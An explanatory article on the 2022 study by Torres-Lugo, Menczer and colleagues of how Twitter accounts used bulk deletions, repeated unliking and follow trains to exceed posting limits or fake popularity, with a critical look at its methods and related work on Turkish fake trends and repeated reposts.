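# Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions: the 2022 Study by Filippo Menczer and Colleagues

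## How did the researchers count deleted tweets that nobody else could see?

*Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* is a study of abuse on Twitter (now X). Christopher Torres-Lugo, Manita Pote, Alexander Nwala and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, which Menczer directs, published it on 31 May 2022 in the proceedings of the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media. They found that some accounts exceeded Twitter's limit of 2,400 tweets a day by deleting tweets in bulk. They also found groups of accounts that repeatedly liked and unliked tweets that their authors later deleted, which can distort how algorithms rank posts.

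The researchers counted deleted tweets using a data stream that Twitter sold to business customers. From it they collected records of about 1.2 billion deletions by 11.6 million accounts.

### Ordinary deletion

People delete tweets for many good reasons, such as correcting mistakes, protecting their privacy or withdrawing something they regret. For years Twitter offered no way to edit a tweet, so fixing a typo meant deleting the tweet and posting it again.

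Researchers had measured this everyday deletion well before 2022. In *Tweets are forever* (2013), Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues examined 1.6 million deleted tweets from 292,000 users over one week. In *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020), Yang, Hui and Menczer cited that work for an average of 7 to 11 deletions per user per week. Bhattacharya and Ganguly, in *Characterizing Deleted Tweets and Their Authors* (2016), followed a sample of active, mainly English-language users through August 2015 and found that 11% of the 43 million tweets they collected were later deleted. After they excluded automated tweets, retweets, non-English tweets and quick corrections, 7% of the remaining tweets had been deleted, and 47% of the users had deleted at least one.

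Bulk deletion can be innocent too. Ringel and Davidson, in *Proactive ephemerality*, interviewed journalists in New York City and found that many used software to delete their tweets en masse to reduce risk. An article in the Columbia Journalism Review contrasts these heavy deleters with "light deleters", who remove only the occasional typo, error or failed joke. A journalist who deletes ten years of tweets in an afternoon will produce thousands of deletions without doing anything wrong. Torres-Lugo and colleagues therefore looked at how often an account deleted tweets and how old those tweets were, as well as how many it deleted.

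Abusive deletion is hard to study because it destroys the evidence. Most research on manipulation relied on Twitter's public APIs, the interfaces through which outside programs request data, and these returned only tweets that still existed. Twitter designed them that way to respect users' decisions to delete. But an account could also post thousands of tweets and delete them, leaving later researchers an almost empty profile. Tuğrulcan Elmas and colleagues documented one such scheme in 2021, in which coordinated accounts pushed a topic into Twitter's trending list and then deleted their tweets to hide where the trend began.

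### The Compliance Firehose

Twitter's developer policy, *Privacy and control are essential*, required companies that stored tweets to delete their copies of any content that had disappeared from the platform, as soon as reasonably possible or within 24 hours of a request. The Compliance Firehose helped them do this by sending a continuous stream of notices about tweets, likes and accounts whose status had changed. Only paying subscribers to Twitter's enterprise service could receive it.

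The researchers used four items from each notice: the action (removing a tweet or a like), the account that took it, the tweet concerned, and the time. The sample deletion notice in X's *Compliance Firehose API* documentation consists of two numeric identifiers and a timestamp in milliseconds, with no text, image or link. The researchers ignored the stream's notices about other events, such as an account becoming private or a user removing location data.

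The stream covers the whole platform, whereas a researcher who collects tweets by keyword sees only the accounts that use those words. Marco Bastos and Shawn Walker said in a conference talk that the stream carried up to 20 million notices an hour on an ordinary day, according to notes by Bruns (2022) in *Understanding the Twitter Compliance API*.

### What the researchers collected

Torres-Lugo and colleagues recorded the stream for 30 consecutive days, from 26 April to 25 May 2021. Each day they kept only the accounts that had deleted at least 10 tweets in the previous 24 hours. They called this threshold "admittedly arbitrary" and did not treat an account as suspicious for meeting it. They used it to exclude people who delete a few tweets at a time, and ten is reasonable because the ordinary user deletes one or two a day. However, an account that deleted nine tweets every day for a month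 would never appear in the data.

For each remaining account, the researchers then requested the public profile from Twitter. The reply showed whether the account was active, suspended or deleted, and for active accounts it included the tweet count, which is the number of tweets the account currently has. The researchers kept suspended accounts, because a suspended user can still delete tweets, but discarded deleted ones. Twitter erases all of an account's tweets 30 days after the user closes it, which produces a burst of deletions unrelated to manipulation. Checking profiles was safer than relying on the closure notices in the stream, which come at least 30 days before the burst. A collection that lasted only 30 days would therefore catch the bursts but miss the notices.

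The researchers got the profile data up to a few hours late because they had to wait until after midnight to learn which accounts had passed the threshold, and because Twitter limited how fast they could request profiles. On an average day they had more than 914,000 accounts to look up. Each tweet count was therefore taken slightly later than the deletions it is paired with, and this small mismatch affects every calculation that uses both.

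Retweets are another possible source of error. When someone deletes a tweet, Twitter also removes other people's retweets of it, and X says this typically triggers delete notices for those retweets too. A frequent retweeter could presumably pass the threshold of ten without deleting anything. Bhattacharya and Ganguly excluded deleted retweets because they could not tell whether the retweeter or the original poster was responsible. Torres-Lugo and colleagues describe no such step, so their 1.2 billion deletions probably include some that the listed account did not choose to make. This matters little for accounts that delete thousands of tweets a day, but it may inflate the number of accounts near the threshold.

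The researchers sorted the accounts as follows. "One-day" and "30-days" refer to the number of days on which an account passed the threshold.

| Category | Accounts | Share of accounts | Share of deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deleters | 11,648,492 | 100% | 100% |
| One-day deleters | 7,938,077 | 68% | 34% |
| 30-days deleters | 27,065 | 0.23% | 4% |
| Suspicious deleters | 1,715 | 0.015% | 1% |

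Suspicious deleters are accounts that, by the researchers' estimate, exceeded Twitter's daily limit on at least one day. They can also belong to one of the other groups. About 3.7 million accounts passed the deletion threshold on 2 to 29 days. These occasional deleters have no row in the table, but they made roughly 62% of all deletions. One-day deleters removed about 50 tweets each, while 30-day deleters removed about 1,800 each over the month.

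The researchers used only deletion metadata, which recorded that an account had removed a given tweet or like at a given time, and did not read the deleted tweets. They said this use of the stream complied with Twitter's guidelines. Twitter's licence barred them from sharing the data, so other researchers cannot rerun the counts. Indiana University's ethics board deemed their analysis of public Twitter content exempt from review.

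It is less clear whether Twitter intended the stream for research. Twitter's guide for subscribers described the notices as "intended solely for maintaining compliance and honoring the actions of Twitter users". In the talk that Bruns recorded, Bastos and Walker reported that, to get access, researchers had to promise not to use the data for research. Subscribers may have had individual agreements with different terms, and the study does not describe the terms that applied to Menczer and his colleagues.

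### Inferring deletions from the tweet count

Researchers without the Compliance Firehose had a cheaper method, which Menczer's group had used in earlier papers. A public profile shows the account's tweet count, and the count falls when the account deletes tweets. Two readings on different days therefore give an estimate of how many tweets have gone. Writing n(t) for the tweet count on day t, the estimate is:

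estimated deletions = n(t) − n(t + 1), whenever the count has fallen.

If an account has 500 tweets on Monday and 400 on Tuesday, it must have deleted at least 100. It may have deleted more. Suppose it deleted 150 tweets and posted 50 new ones: the count still falls from 500 to 400, and the estimate is still 100. In general, if the account deletes d tweets and posts p tweets between the two readings, then

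n(t) − n(t + 1) = d − p.

The estimate is too low by the number of new tweets, so it is a lower bound. If an account posts at least as many tweets as it deletes, its count doesn't fall and the method detects nothing. An account that posts 200 tweets in the morning and deletes 200 in the evening looks the same as one that did nothing all day. The method therefore works worst on accounts that post and delete heavily on the same day, which are the ones a researcher looking for this kind of abuse most wants to find.

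Yang and colleagues, who studied accounts that discussed the 2018 US midterm elections, counted a drop of 100 tweets or more as abnormal and acknowledged that they could not detect every deletion. Torres-Lugo, Yang and Menczer (2021), in *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter*, applied the method to accounts that organised follow trains, which are tweets listing many accounts for others to follow. They estimated that these organisers deleted at least 420 tweets a day on average, and warned that the true number could be much larger. Neither team had a true count, so they could not measure how many deletions they had missed.

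The Compliance Firehose supplied one. Torres-Lugo and colleagues compared the estimate with the actual number of deletions in about 1.3 million cases, each consisting of one account on one day, from 748,000 accounts. They used only cases where the estimate came to 10 or more. Sometimes a tweet count or a deletion count was missing for a day or longer, and then they took the fall between the two nearest usable readings, on days t₁ and t₂, and spread it evenly:

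estimated deletions per day = (n(t₁) − n(t₂)) / (t₂ − t₁).

The accounts had deleted 171 tweets a day on average. The tweet-count method gave 94, which is 45% too low. By the arithmetic above, new tweets posted between readings should account for most of the 77 missed deletions. For some individual accounts, the error was orders of magnitude larger.

In a minority of cases the method gave too high a figure, so it is not a strict lower bound. Some of these overestimates occurred because the profile data was collected late, and a count taken at three in the morning already reflects deletions made after midnight. Others came from averaging over missing days. If an account deleted most of its tweets early in a gap, spreading the deletions evenly assigns too many to the last day. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the comparison without the gaps and when they used each account's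 median.

The 45% figure comes from accounts that deleted much more heavily than usual, with a mean of 171 deletions. Across the whole dataset, 914,000 accounts deleted about 40 million tweets on an average day, or roughly 44 each, and on 26 April the median account deleted 16. The comparison also excludes days when an account's tweet count held steady or rose. The method misses every deletion on those days, so its overall shortfall must be greater than 45%. Many accounts could not be compared at all, because the researchers requested a profile only on days when an account had passed the threshold, and an account that passed it once had only one tweet count on record.

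They also tested the method as an outsider would have to use it, without the Compliance Firehose to show which accounts to examine. For 24 hours on 16 and 17 December 2021, they collected a random 1% sample of public tweets. Each tweet came with a copy of its author's profile, which included a tweet count, so they could compare counts for any account that appeared at least twice. The average estimate was 113 deletions, which they reported as 34% below the true figure.

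The second percentage is much weaker evidence than the first. It uses the same true figure of 171, which comes from different accounts seven months earlier, and nobody knows how many tweets the December accounts really deleted. Those accounts are also atypical. An account has to post around 200 tweets in a day to appear twice, on average, in a 1% sample, and Yang and colleagues had already shown that sampling by tweet volume favours hyperactive accounts. The gap between 113 and 171 could reflect error in the method, a difference between the two populations, or both. The comparison between 94 and 171 establishes the undercount because it uses the same accounts on the same days.

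Torres-Lugo and colleagues judged unworkable two methods that could in principle do better without buying the stream, checking profiles every few minutes and recording a set of accounts' tweets as they appear. Both require the researcher to know in advance which accounts to watch, and Twitter's caps on requests kept the number of accounts small. Once the true deletions are known, adding an account's deletions for the day to the day's change in its tweet count gives the number of tweets it posted, including those it had already removed.

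## How could deleting tweets let an account post more than the daily limit?

About 914,000 accounts passed the threshold on an average day, typically with a median of 16 deletions. About 0.04% of them, or roughly 370 accounts, deleted at least 3,200 tweets, which Torres-Lugo and colleagues took as a strong sign of deletion software. Together, those accounts must have made more than a million deletions.

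Twitter's daily limit applies to posting, so deleting thousands of tweets in a day does not by itself break it. In their earlier paper on follow trains, Torres-Lugo and colleagues noticed accounts that deleted far more tweets in a day than Twitter allowed anyone to post. Such an account may have flooded the platform, or it may have cleared out tweets built up over years.

### Telling suspicious deletion from the ordinary kind

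To tell suspicious deletions from innocent ones, Torres-Lugo and colleagues considered the volume, frequency and age of an account's deletions together. A single large purge of old tweets is not suspicious, and neither is deleting a few recent ones, since some people want their posts to disappear quickly, as they do on Snapchat. Deleting thousands of new tweets every day is harder to explain innocently.

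The researchers grouped accounts by how many days they passed the threshold, from one to 30. In every group, the median account deleted between 10 and 100 tweets a day, and a minority of accounts made most of the deletions. The median was highest in the 30-day group, so the accounts that deleted most often also tended to delete the most tweets per day.

The groups differed much more in the age of the tweets they deleted. The researchers calculated the median age of each account's deleted tweets, then took the median of those figures for each group. It was 375 days for the one-day deleters, 39 days for the 30-days deleters, and 57 days for the suspicious deleters, the accounts that apparently exceeded the daily limit.

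The number of accounts drops steeply between 2,400 and 3,200 deletions per day. The researchers think the lower figure stands out probably because some accounts posted the daily maximum of 2,400 tweets and then deleted them all.

The higher figure probably comes from how deletion software works. A program needs a tweet's identifier to delete it, and the easiest way to get identifiers is to request the user's timeline. According to Twitter's *GET statuses/user_timeline* documentation, this request returned at most 200 tweets at a time and could reach only the 3,200 most recent, including retweets. A program that relied on it would stop after 16 full requests, however many tweets the account had. Torres-Lugo and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture. It fits their data well because the peak at about 3,200 appears among the one-day deleters, where one would expect to find people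 who ran a clean-up tool once.

### The limit and the way around it

In early 2021, Twitter allowed each account 2,400 tweets a day and divided this allowance into smaller, undisclosed limits for "semi-hourly intervals". Retweets counted towards the total, as did tweets sent from any device or through outside software. A user who reached the limit got an error message and had to wait a few hours. Twitter said the limits reduced strain on its systems and prevented downtime. It did not specify whether deleted tweets still counted towards the daily limit.

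If deleted tweets did not count toward the daily limit, an account could exceed it by deleting tweets as it went. Torres-Lugo and colleagues illustrated this with an account that posts one tweet every six seconds, or 600 an hour. After four hours it reaches 2,400 tweets, deletes them all and starts again. Six rounds fit into a day, so the account posts 6 × 2,400 = 14,400 tweets without ever having more than 2,400 of that day's tweets on its profile.

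The researchers called this a simplified scenario because Twitter also had shorter-term limits. Twitter's *Rate limits* page listed one of them, a maximum of 300 tweets and retweets in three hours for anyone posting through the standard API, or 2,400 over a full day. An account posting every six seconds would send 1,800 in three hours, six times that limit. If Twitter enforced the limit by counting requests to post, deleting tweets would not have helped. This comparison is not in the paper, but it suggests that an account flooding Twitter in practice would have needed to post by another route or have special access.

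The study did not test how Twitter calculated the limit. The researchers could see that an account had posted more than 2,400 tweets in a day and had deleted many, but not whether the deletions allowed the extra posts. They describe one account, opened in August 2018, that tweeted what looked like coded content. It deleted large numbers of tweets but still had 7.5 million when they wrote the paper. The paper was published less than 1,400 days after the start of August 2018, so the account must have gained more than 5,300 surviving tweets a day on average. Deletion cannot explain how an account exceeds the limit with tweets it never deleted. This calculation, which is not in the study, implies that Twitter failed to apply the limit to at least this account or had exempted it.

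### Estimating how many tweets an account posted

To estimate a day's posts, the researchers added an account's recorded deletions to the change in its tweet count. With n(t) for the tweet count on day t, as before, and d for the deletions that the Compliance Firehose recorded between the two readings:

tweets posted = n(t) − n(t − 1) + d.

Suppose an account deletes 3,100 tweets in a day, but its tweet count falls by only 500, from 10,000 to 9,500. The account must have posted 2,600 tweets that day (3,100 − 500), which is 200 more than the limit. The age of the deleted tweets doesn't matter, because each deletion lowers the count by one.

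The estimate works even if an account completes all six rounds of the researchers' scenario and deletes the last batch too. Its tweet count ends the day unchanged, but the estimate is 0 + 14,400 = 14,400 tweets.

The calculation requires tweet counts from two consecutive days, so the researchers could normally make it only for accounts that passed the deletion threshold on both days. It would have missed an account that exceeded the limit on a single day and deleted nothing on the days around it, so in this respect the method undercounts.

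Torres-Lugo and colleagues found 1,715 accounts that appeared to exceed the daily limit of 2,400 tweets at least once. Of these, 120 did so on more than one day. The highest daily totals among those 120 were above 26,000 tweets, nearly 11 times the limit.

### False positives from outdated tweet counts

The estimates for a few accounts were much higher, at hundreds of thousands of tweets in a day, or more than one every second. The Compliance Firehose showed a huge number of deletions by these accounts, but their tweet counts had not fallen to match. The researchers suspected that the counts were out of date. Twitter kept its data in several places, and the data centre that answered their request might not yet have recorded all the deletions.

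The same fault could make an ordinary clean-up look like flooding. Suppose a user with 10,000 tweets deletes 3,000 old ones and posts nothing, then deletes another 20 on the second day. The table gives the estimate with a correct count and with a count that updates a day late.

| Reading | Change in tweet count | Tweets deleted | Estimated tweets posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, correct count | −3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
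| Day 1, outdated count | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Day 2, after the count catches up | −3,020 | 20 | −3,000 |

With the outdated count, someone who posted nothing appears to have exceeded the limit by 600 tweets. The estimate in the last row could help catch this error, although the study does not describe such a check. Nobody can post −3,000 tweets, so a large negative estimate right after a large positive one indicates a faulty count. Adding the estimates for the two days gives the correct total, zero.

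The delay in collecting profiles could cause the same problem even if every count was correct. Suppose the user deletes the 3,000 tweets at one o'clock on Tuesday morning, and the researchers request Monday's profile an hour later. Monday's reading already reflects the deletions, so the count barely changes between then and Tuesday's reading. But the deletion notices are dated Tuesday, so Tuesday's estimate comes to about 3,000 posts. The researchers acknowledged that the delay made their totals approximate, but they didn't work through a case like this one.

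How many of the 1,715 accounts were false positives is unknown, but several of the published figures suggest that there could be many. Each of the following points is an inference that the paper does not draw:

- **Mass deletions were common enough.** If about 370 accounts a day deleted at least 3,200 tweets, there were around 11,000 such cases over the month. Any of them could produce a false positive if the tweet count was wrong, because 3,200 is already above the limit. Only some would have had profile readings on consecutive days, but the researchers flagged just 1,595 accounts a single time.
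- **The deleted tweets were too old.** An account that posts and deletes in rounds removes tweets that are a few hours old. For half of the suspicious deleters, the median deleted tweet was at least 57 days old. These accounts may have flooded on one day and cleared out old tweets on others, but a clean-up alone would explain the figure.
- **Most accounts deleted too little.** The suspicious deleters made slightly more than 1% of the 1.2 billion deletions, or about 7,000 each over 30 days. One or two clean-ups would be enough to reach that total. An account following the six-round scenario would pass it in the first day.

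### Why the 120 repeat cases are better evidence

An outdated count is much less likely to explain an account that exceeded the limit repeatedly, because the count would have to be wrong on at least two days and the account would have to delete a very large number of tweets on both. Torres-Lugo and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 120 accounts that did so, to focus on the most likely violators. This group had no totals in the hundreds of thousands, as one would expect if those came from occasional faults in the data, but it still had totals of up to about 26,000.

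Even repeated violations could be counting errors. Someone who deletes tweets over several days gives Twitter several chances to return an outdated count, and counts may be most likely to lag during heavy deletion. If so, errors on two different days are more likely than they would be if the errors were independent. Still, 120 is a far safer estimate than 1,715 for the number of accounts that really posted more than 2,400 tweets in a day.

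Posting that many tweets was not necessarily abuse. The researchers noted that some accounts, such as Amazon's customer service account, @AmazonHelp, might have a special arrangement with Twitter. A large company answering complaints could have good reason to send thousands of replies a day. In *New developer requirements to protect our platform* (2018), Twitter announced a default cap of 300 tweets and retweets per three hours for each app, and invited developers with a valid need to apply for an exemption. That exemption lifted the app's cap but not the limits on individual users, so @AmazonHelp presumably had some further permission.

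Permission to exceed the limit is a bigger concern for the 120 accounts that did so repeatedly than for the rest, because a busy customer service account would exceed it day after day. The researchers' chart marks @AmazonHelp on more than one day, so it is one of the 120. They did not report how many of the other 119 had similar permission, or whether the account that posted more than 26,000 tweets was one of them.

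## How could repeated likes and follow trains make accounts look popular?

Besides flooding, which gets an account noticed through volume, Torres-Lugo and colleagues reported another form of abuse: groups of accounts repeatedly liked and unliked the same tweets before the author deleted them. They interpreted this as a way for accounts to get noticed by looking popular.

Likes were worth faking because Twitter's ranking and recommendation systems favoured tweets and users with many likes. Platforms commonly treat popularity as a sign of quality, so a few hundred fake likes might bring a tweet real readers. Some businesses, such as the "like farms" that offered likes for Facebook pages, sell fake popularity.

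Twitter's caps on data requests made likes hard to study directly, so the researchers relied on the Compliance Firehose's notices of removed likes. They had no record of the likes themselves, but each removal meant that the account had previously liked the tweet.

### Finding the repeat unlikers

People unlike tweets for ordinary reasons, such as having tapped the like button by accident. Deleting a tweet also removes its likes, and the stream included those removals. Deleting a tweet with 1,000 likes could therefore produce 1,000 unlike notices, even though the people who had liked it never unliked it.

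A tweet can be deleted only once, so its deletion explains at most one notice per liker. A single notice therefore doesn't show that the account unliked the tweet itself. But an account with five notices for one tweet must have unliked it at least four times, assuming Twitter sent no duplicates.

The researchers gathered the unlike notices for the deleted tweets in their dataset and processed them in four steps:

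1. They linked each deleted tweet to the account that deleted it and to the accounts that had liked it. Each link between a liker and a tweet carried the number of unlike notices.
2. They removed every liker who had unliked the same tweet fewer than five times, which eliminated 93.5% of the likers.
3. They took the tweets out of the network and joined each remaining liker directly to the deleter.
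4. They discarded clusters of fewer than 10 accounts, which left 1.7% of the clusters.

Suppose that Dana posts two tweets and later deletes both, and that four people had liked them:

| Liker | Tweet | What the liker did | Unlike notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | First | Liked and unliked it seven times | 7 |
| Ben | Second | Unliked it four times, then left a fifth like in place until Dana deleted the tweet | 5 |
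| Carl | First | Unliked it once by mistake and liked it again | 2 |
| Eve | Both | Liked each tweet once and never unliked either | 1 for each tweet |

Carl and Eve drop out at the second step. Ana and Ben stay, and the third step links both to Dana. If Ben also kept liking and unliking a tweet that Farid deleted, Farid would belong to the same cluster, because a cluster contains every account linked to the others, directly or through other accounts. The four accounts would still fall short of the minimum of 10, so the researchers would have ignored them.

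### What the clusters looked like

The remaining clusters contained 1,884 accounts. An account can both like other people's tweets and delete its own, so the researchers compared each account's unlikes with its deletions to determine whether it was mainly a liker or a deleter. Most clusters had one deleter in the middle and several likers around it.

The researchers illustrated two clusters with screenshots. The account at the centre of one had hundreds of thousands of followers and a profile that mentioned fashion and advertising. The screenshot from the other shows a tweet promising more than 100 followers in 30 minutes to anyone who completed some tasks. The researchers thought both accounts were probably breaking Twitter's rules. They did not report how many other clusters had similar accounts at the centre.

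If someone were directing a group of accounts at a customer's tweets, one would expect to see one deleter surrounded by likers. However, the method only requires that the likers repeatedly unliked tweets by the same person, not that they acted together, so a very popular account could attract such a cluster by chance. If a tweet had 100,000 likes, and one liker in 10,000 unliked it five times for whatever reason, the result would be a cluster of 11 accounts. The notices' timestamps could have shown whether the likers acted at the same moments, but the paper reports no such check.

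The owners of the accounts that liked the posts may not have known about the likes. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) investigated a family of web games called RoundYearFun after finding complaints from users that the games posted and followed accounts on their behalf. They connected a nearly empty test account to one of the games, and the game's app made it follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts from others, without any notification. The test shows that an account can take part in a liking scheme without its owner's knowledge, but the researchers did not report any unliking, and nothing connects these games to the 2021 clusters.

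The count of 1,884 could also be far too low, because it covers only later-deleted tweets by accounts that passed the threshold of 10 deletions in a day. Torres-Lugo and colleagues suspected that studying all unlikes would reveal significantly more abusive accounts and might show how commercial services inflate likes.

### Could liking and unliking affect ranking?

Torres-Lugo and colleagues wrote that the behaviour "can manipulate ranking algorithms", but they did not measure this effect and had no data on where the tweets appeared or how many people saw them. In their 2026 paper, Pote and colleagues went further and described the earlier finding as repeated likes and unlikes "to manipulate platform ranking algorithms". The unlike notices cannot establish that purpose, because they record only what an account did.

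How the tactic would help is a matter of conjecture. An account can have only one like on a tweet at a time. If it likes a tweet k times and unlikes it k times, it adds

k − k = 0

likes to the total. Anyone who wanted the tweet to show more likes would do better to like it once and stop.

Repeatedly liking and unliking a tweet could make it seem more popular if the ranking system counted each new like and ignored withdrawals. If ten accounts each liked a tweet five times in an hour, such a system would count 50 likes for that hour, even though the tweet never showed more than 10 from them. The researchers presented no evidence that Twitter's feed worked this way. The likers may also have had another aim, such as completing tasks required by the follower scheme.

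An answer for 2021 might not apply today. X (2026) says in the notes to a May code release that its feed ranks everything with a model adapted from Grok-1, a language model that xAI released.

### Fake trends in Turkey

Twitter's trending topics algorithm did keep counting tweets after users had deleted them, as *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) showed. Attackers in Turkey used this to put topics of their choice in front of millions of users.

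In a typical attack, hundreds of accounts tweeted the same keyword within a few minutes. Each added a few random words from a Turkish word list, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", apparently to get past Twitter's spam filters. The accounts then deleted the tweets, usually within 10 minutes. People who clicked on the new trend found none of the tweets that had created it, and the attackers' clients could post their own messages at the top of an empty page.

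The researchers defined the timing of an attack with three limits. If tweet i was posted at time pᵢ and deleted at time dᵢ, then an attack requires that

max(p) − min(p) < αₚ, max(d) − min(d) < α_d, and dᵢ − pᵢ < θ for every tweet.

The accounts post at nearly the same time, delete at nearly the same time, and leave each tweet up only briefly. The definition also requires a minimum number of tweets and text that is ready-made or machine-generated.

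Unlike Menczer's group, Elmas and his co-authors could read the deleted tweets, because they used an archive of Twitter's 1% sample that had captured the tweets before the attackers deleted them. They flagged a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted tweets of random words that mentioned it, and if more than 45% of all the random-word tweets mentioning it had been deleted. Four tweets in a 1% sample correspond to about 400 on the platform. On 851 trends the researchers had labelled by hand, this rule flagged no genuine trends as fake and missed about 1% of the fakes.

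To observe the scheme from the inside, the researchers also set up an account and gave its password to a website that promised free followers. Over six months, the attackers used the account to post and delete 563 tweets.

Elmas and colleagues found that attackers used 108,682 accounts to promote 19,485 keywords between June 2015 and September 2019. This scale was much larger than anything in the study of likes, although that study covered only one month. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up 47.5% of Turkey's top five trends on an average day, and about 20% of the top 10 worldwide.

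There is good evidence that the tactic worked. In 71% of the 1,650 attacks for which the researchers knew when the keyword began to trend, the attackers had already deleted every attack tweet in the sample by then. Their tweets were typically about five minutes old when the keyword began to trend, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. In about nine cases out of ten, deleted tweets made up at least half of the tweets about the keyword before it trended, so there was little genuine interest to explain its rise.

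In *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, Elmas (2023) extended the count to 2022 and found about 29,000 fake trends and more than 212,000 accounts. Twitter removed or disabled the accounts in bulk several times, but the attackers replaced them, often with accounts they had created a year or more earlier. The attacks were still going on in April 2023.

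Twitter's trends list was separate from the system that ranked tweets in the feed, so its weakness doesn't prove that repeated likes worked. But it shows that users could inflate at least one of Twitter's measures of popularity with actions they immediately reversed.

### Repeated reposts on X

A study of reposts (formerly called retweets) comes closer to testing whether repetition brings in more readers. On X, a user can undo a repost and then repost the same post, which puts it back into followers' timelines. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) examined 4.43 billion reposts made between April 2025 and March 2026. All were of posts that X classified as Japanese-language and that had drawn at least 1,000 reactions.

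Repeated reposting was rare, occurring in only 0.2% of user-post pairs. About 357,000 accounts reposted the same post at least three times, but 8,685 of them, which did this to 100 or more posts each, were responsible for 88% of the cases.

To see whether repetition helped, the researchers matched posts that received repeat reposts early on with posts that had grown in the same way until then but had received none. After seven days, they counted the different accounts that had reacted to each post, so repeats did not add to the total.

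Posts with more repeats did not reach more people. The usual reach of the reposting account mattered instead, which the researchers estimated from how many people reacted after it reposted something once. When an account with low reach did the repeating, the post reached a little over 40% as many people as its matched post. The difference almost vanished when the researchers compared repeated reposts with single reposts by accounts of similar reach. Repeatedly reposted posts then reached between 6% fewer and 4% more people, depending on the length of the early period considered, except that posts repeated within the first hour reached about 20% more.

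Toya and colleagues warned that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. Accounts with few followers may repeat posts because they are failing, which would make repetition look harmful. The researchers could find a suitable match for at most 7% of the posts with repeats. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that repeated likes bring in many new readers, because a repost goes straight to an account's followers and repeating it should be more effective than repeating a like.

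Repetition inflated the activity figures because X's data recorded every repost as a new reaction. A ranking system that relied on those raw totals would overestimate how many people were interested.

### Follow trains

Follower counts are another sign of popularity. Accounts can raise them through follow trains, which are tweets that list accounts for others to follow. Torres-Lugo and colleagues documented the practice in their 2021 paper. The deletions paper cites this work but does not measure follow trains.

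The researchers counted a tweet as a follow train if it mentioned at least nine other accounts and contained an image or other media. They called the accounts that posted these tweets "conductors" and the accounts listed in them "riders". An account in both groups counted as a conductor.

The researchers started from one prominent pro-Trump conductor, collected the riders in its train tweets, searched those riders' tweets for more trains, and repeated the process until they found no new accounts. They ignored train tweets with fewer than 40 retweets. After they removed verified, inactive, non-political and anti-Trump accounts by hand, 182 conductors and 8,126 riders remained, all from February 2020. The results therefore describe one political network. Anti-Trump trains also existed, but the researchers did not analyse them.

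Riders wanted followers partly because of another Twitter limit. An account that followed more than 5,000 others could follow more only if it had a similar number of followers. The riders had about as many followers as accounts they followed, as expected if they were gaining followers in order to keep following new accounts.

To measure the benefit, the researchers drew on a 10% sample of public tweets, each of which came with its author's follower count at the time. They chose 394 riders that many train tweets had mentioned, and picked one of those tweets for each rider. They then compared two rates:

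growth before = f₁ / (t₁ − t₀)

growth after = (f₂ − f₁) / (t₂ − t_train)

Here t₀ is when the rider's account was created and t_train is when the train tweet appeared. f₁ is the rider's follower count at t₁, the time of their last tweet before the train. f₂ is their highest follower count in the 48 hours after the train, recorded at t₂. For the median rider, growth after the train was more than six times growth before it.

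The true effect is probably smaller, because growth before the train is averaged over the account's whole life. A rider with 10,000 followers after 1,000 days has averaged 10 a day, but it may have been gaining 60 a day for months. If it also gained 60 on the day after the train, the formula would show a six-fold increase even though its growth rate hadn't changed.

The second formula has its own flaw, which the paper does not discuss. It counts followers gained since t₁, which can be up to 24 hours before the train, but divides them only by the time since the train. A rider that steadily gains 10 followers a day and tweets 12 hours before and 12 hours after the train would gain 10 followers between the tweets, but the formula would divide them by half a day and give 20 a day. Using the highest later count also favours a large increase. These riders appeared in many trains, so the figure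 can't be attributed to a single tweet. Trains may well have worked, but a comparison with similar accounts that no train had mentioned would have been stronger evidence.

Conductors deleted an average of at least 420 tweets a day, compared with 83 for riders and 73 for other Trump supporters. Twitter's terms barred the researchers from inspecting deleted tweets, so they could not tell how many of the conductors' deleted tweets were train tweets. Elmas later described follow trains as tweets that users post to promote each other and then delete, but this evidence does not establish that users deleted the train tweets.

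Deleting a train tweet would make sense because the new followers stay after the tweet is gone. A fake trend also outlasts the tweets that created it. But when an account unlikes a tweet, it removes the like that made the tweet look popular.

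## Did Twitter act on these accounts, and what could a platform do now?

Torres-Lugo and colleagues could not read the deleted tweets, so they looked for clues in the accounts' public profiles. In September 2021 they also checked how many of the accounts Twitter had suspended.

### Who was deleting?

English and Japanese were the most common languages in the profile descriptions of the 30-days deleters and the suspicious deleters. The researchers made word clouds of the English descriptions and picked out "follow", "backup" and "promo" as words that could indicate activities Twitter restricted. They concluded that the suspicious deleters and the top 10% of 30-days deleters appeared to use deletion to post such material without getting caught.

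The words alone are weak evidence for that. A word cloud doesn't show how many accounts used a term, and many ordinary profiles ask people to follow the owner elsewhere. A "backup" account may be a precaution against suspension or just a spare.

Two accounts that posted and deleted large numbers of tweets were posting what looked like coded messages. One of them was the account with 7.5 million surviving tweets. The researchers did not work out what the messages were for, and Twitter had suspended neither account by the time they wrote the paper.

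### Bot scores

The researchers also scored the accounts with BotometerLite, a machine-learning model that Menczer's group built to detect bots, which are accounts at least partly controlled by software. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean an account looks more automated. Accounts that deleted tweets on more days of the month tended to score higher.

BotometerLite is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each classify an account as bot or human. In the basic version of this method, the score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot, although users often read it that way, as Yang, Varol and colleagues explain in *Social Bots* (2023). BotometerLite's developers had eight collections of labelled accounts to train it on. Some seemed to contradict each other, so the developers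 tried every combination and chose one that used five.

BotometerLite uses only profile data, which makes it fast. Twitter's limits on data requests allowed the full version of Botometer to check 43,200 accounts a day, so checking the study's 11.6 million accounts would have taken about 270 days. BotometerLite could use the profiles that the researchers had already requested. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the faster model is somewhat less accurate. Profile data also includes the tweet count, which heavy deletion lowers, so deletion could itself change an account's score.

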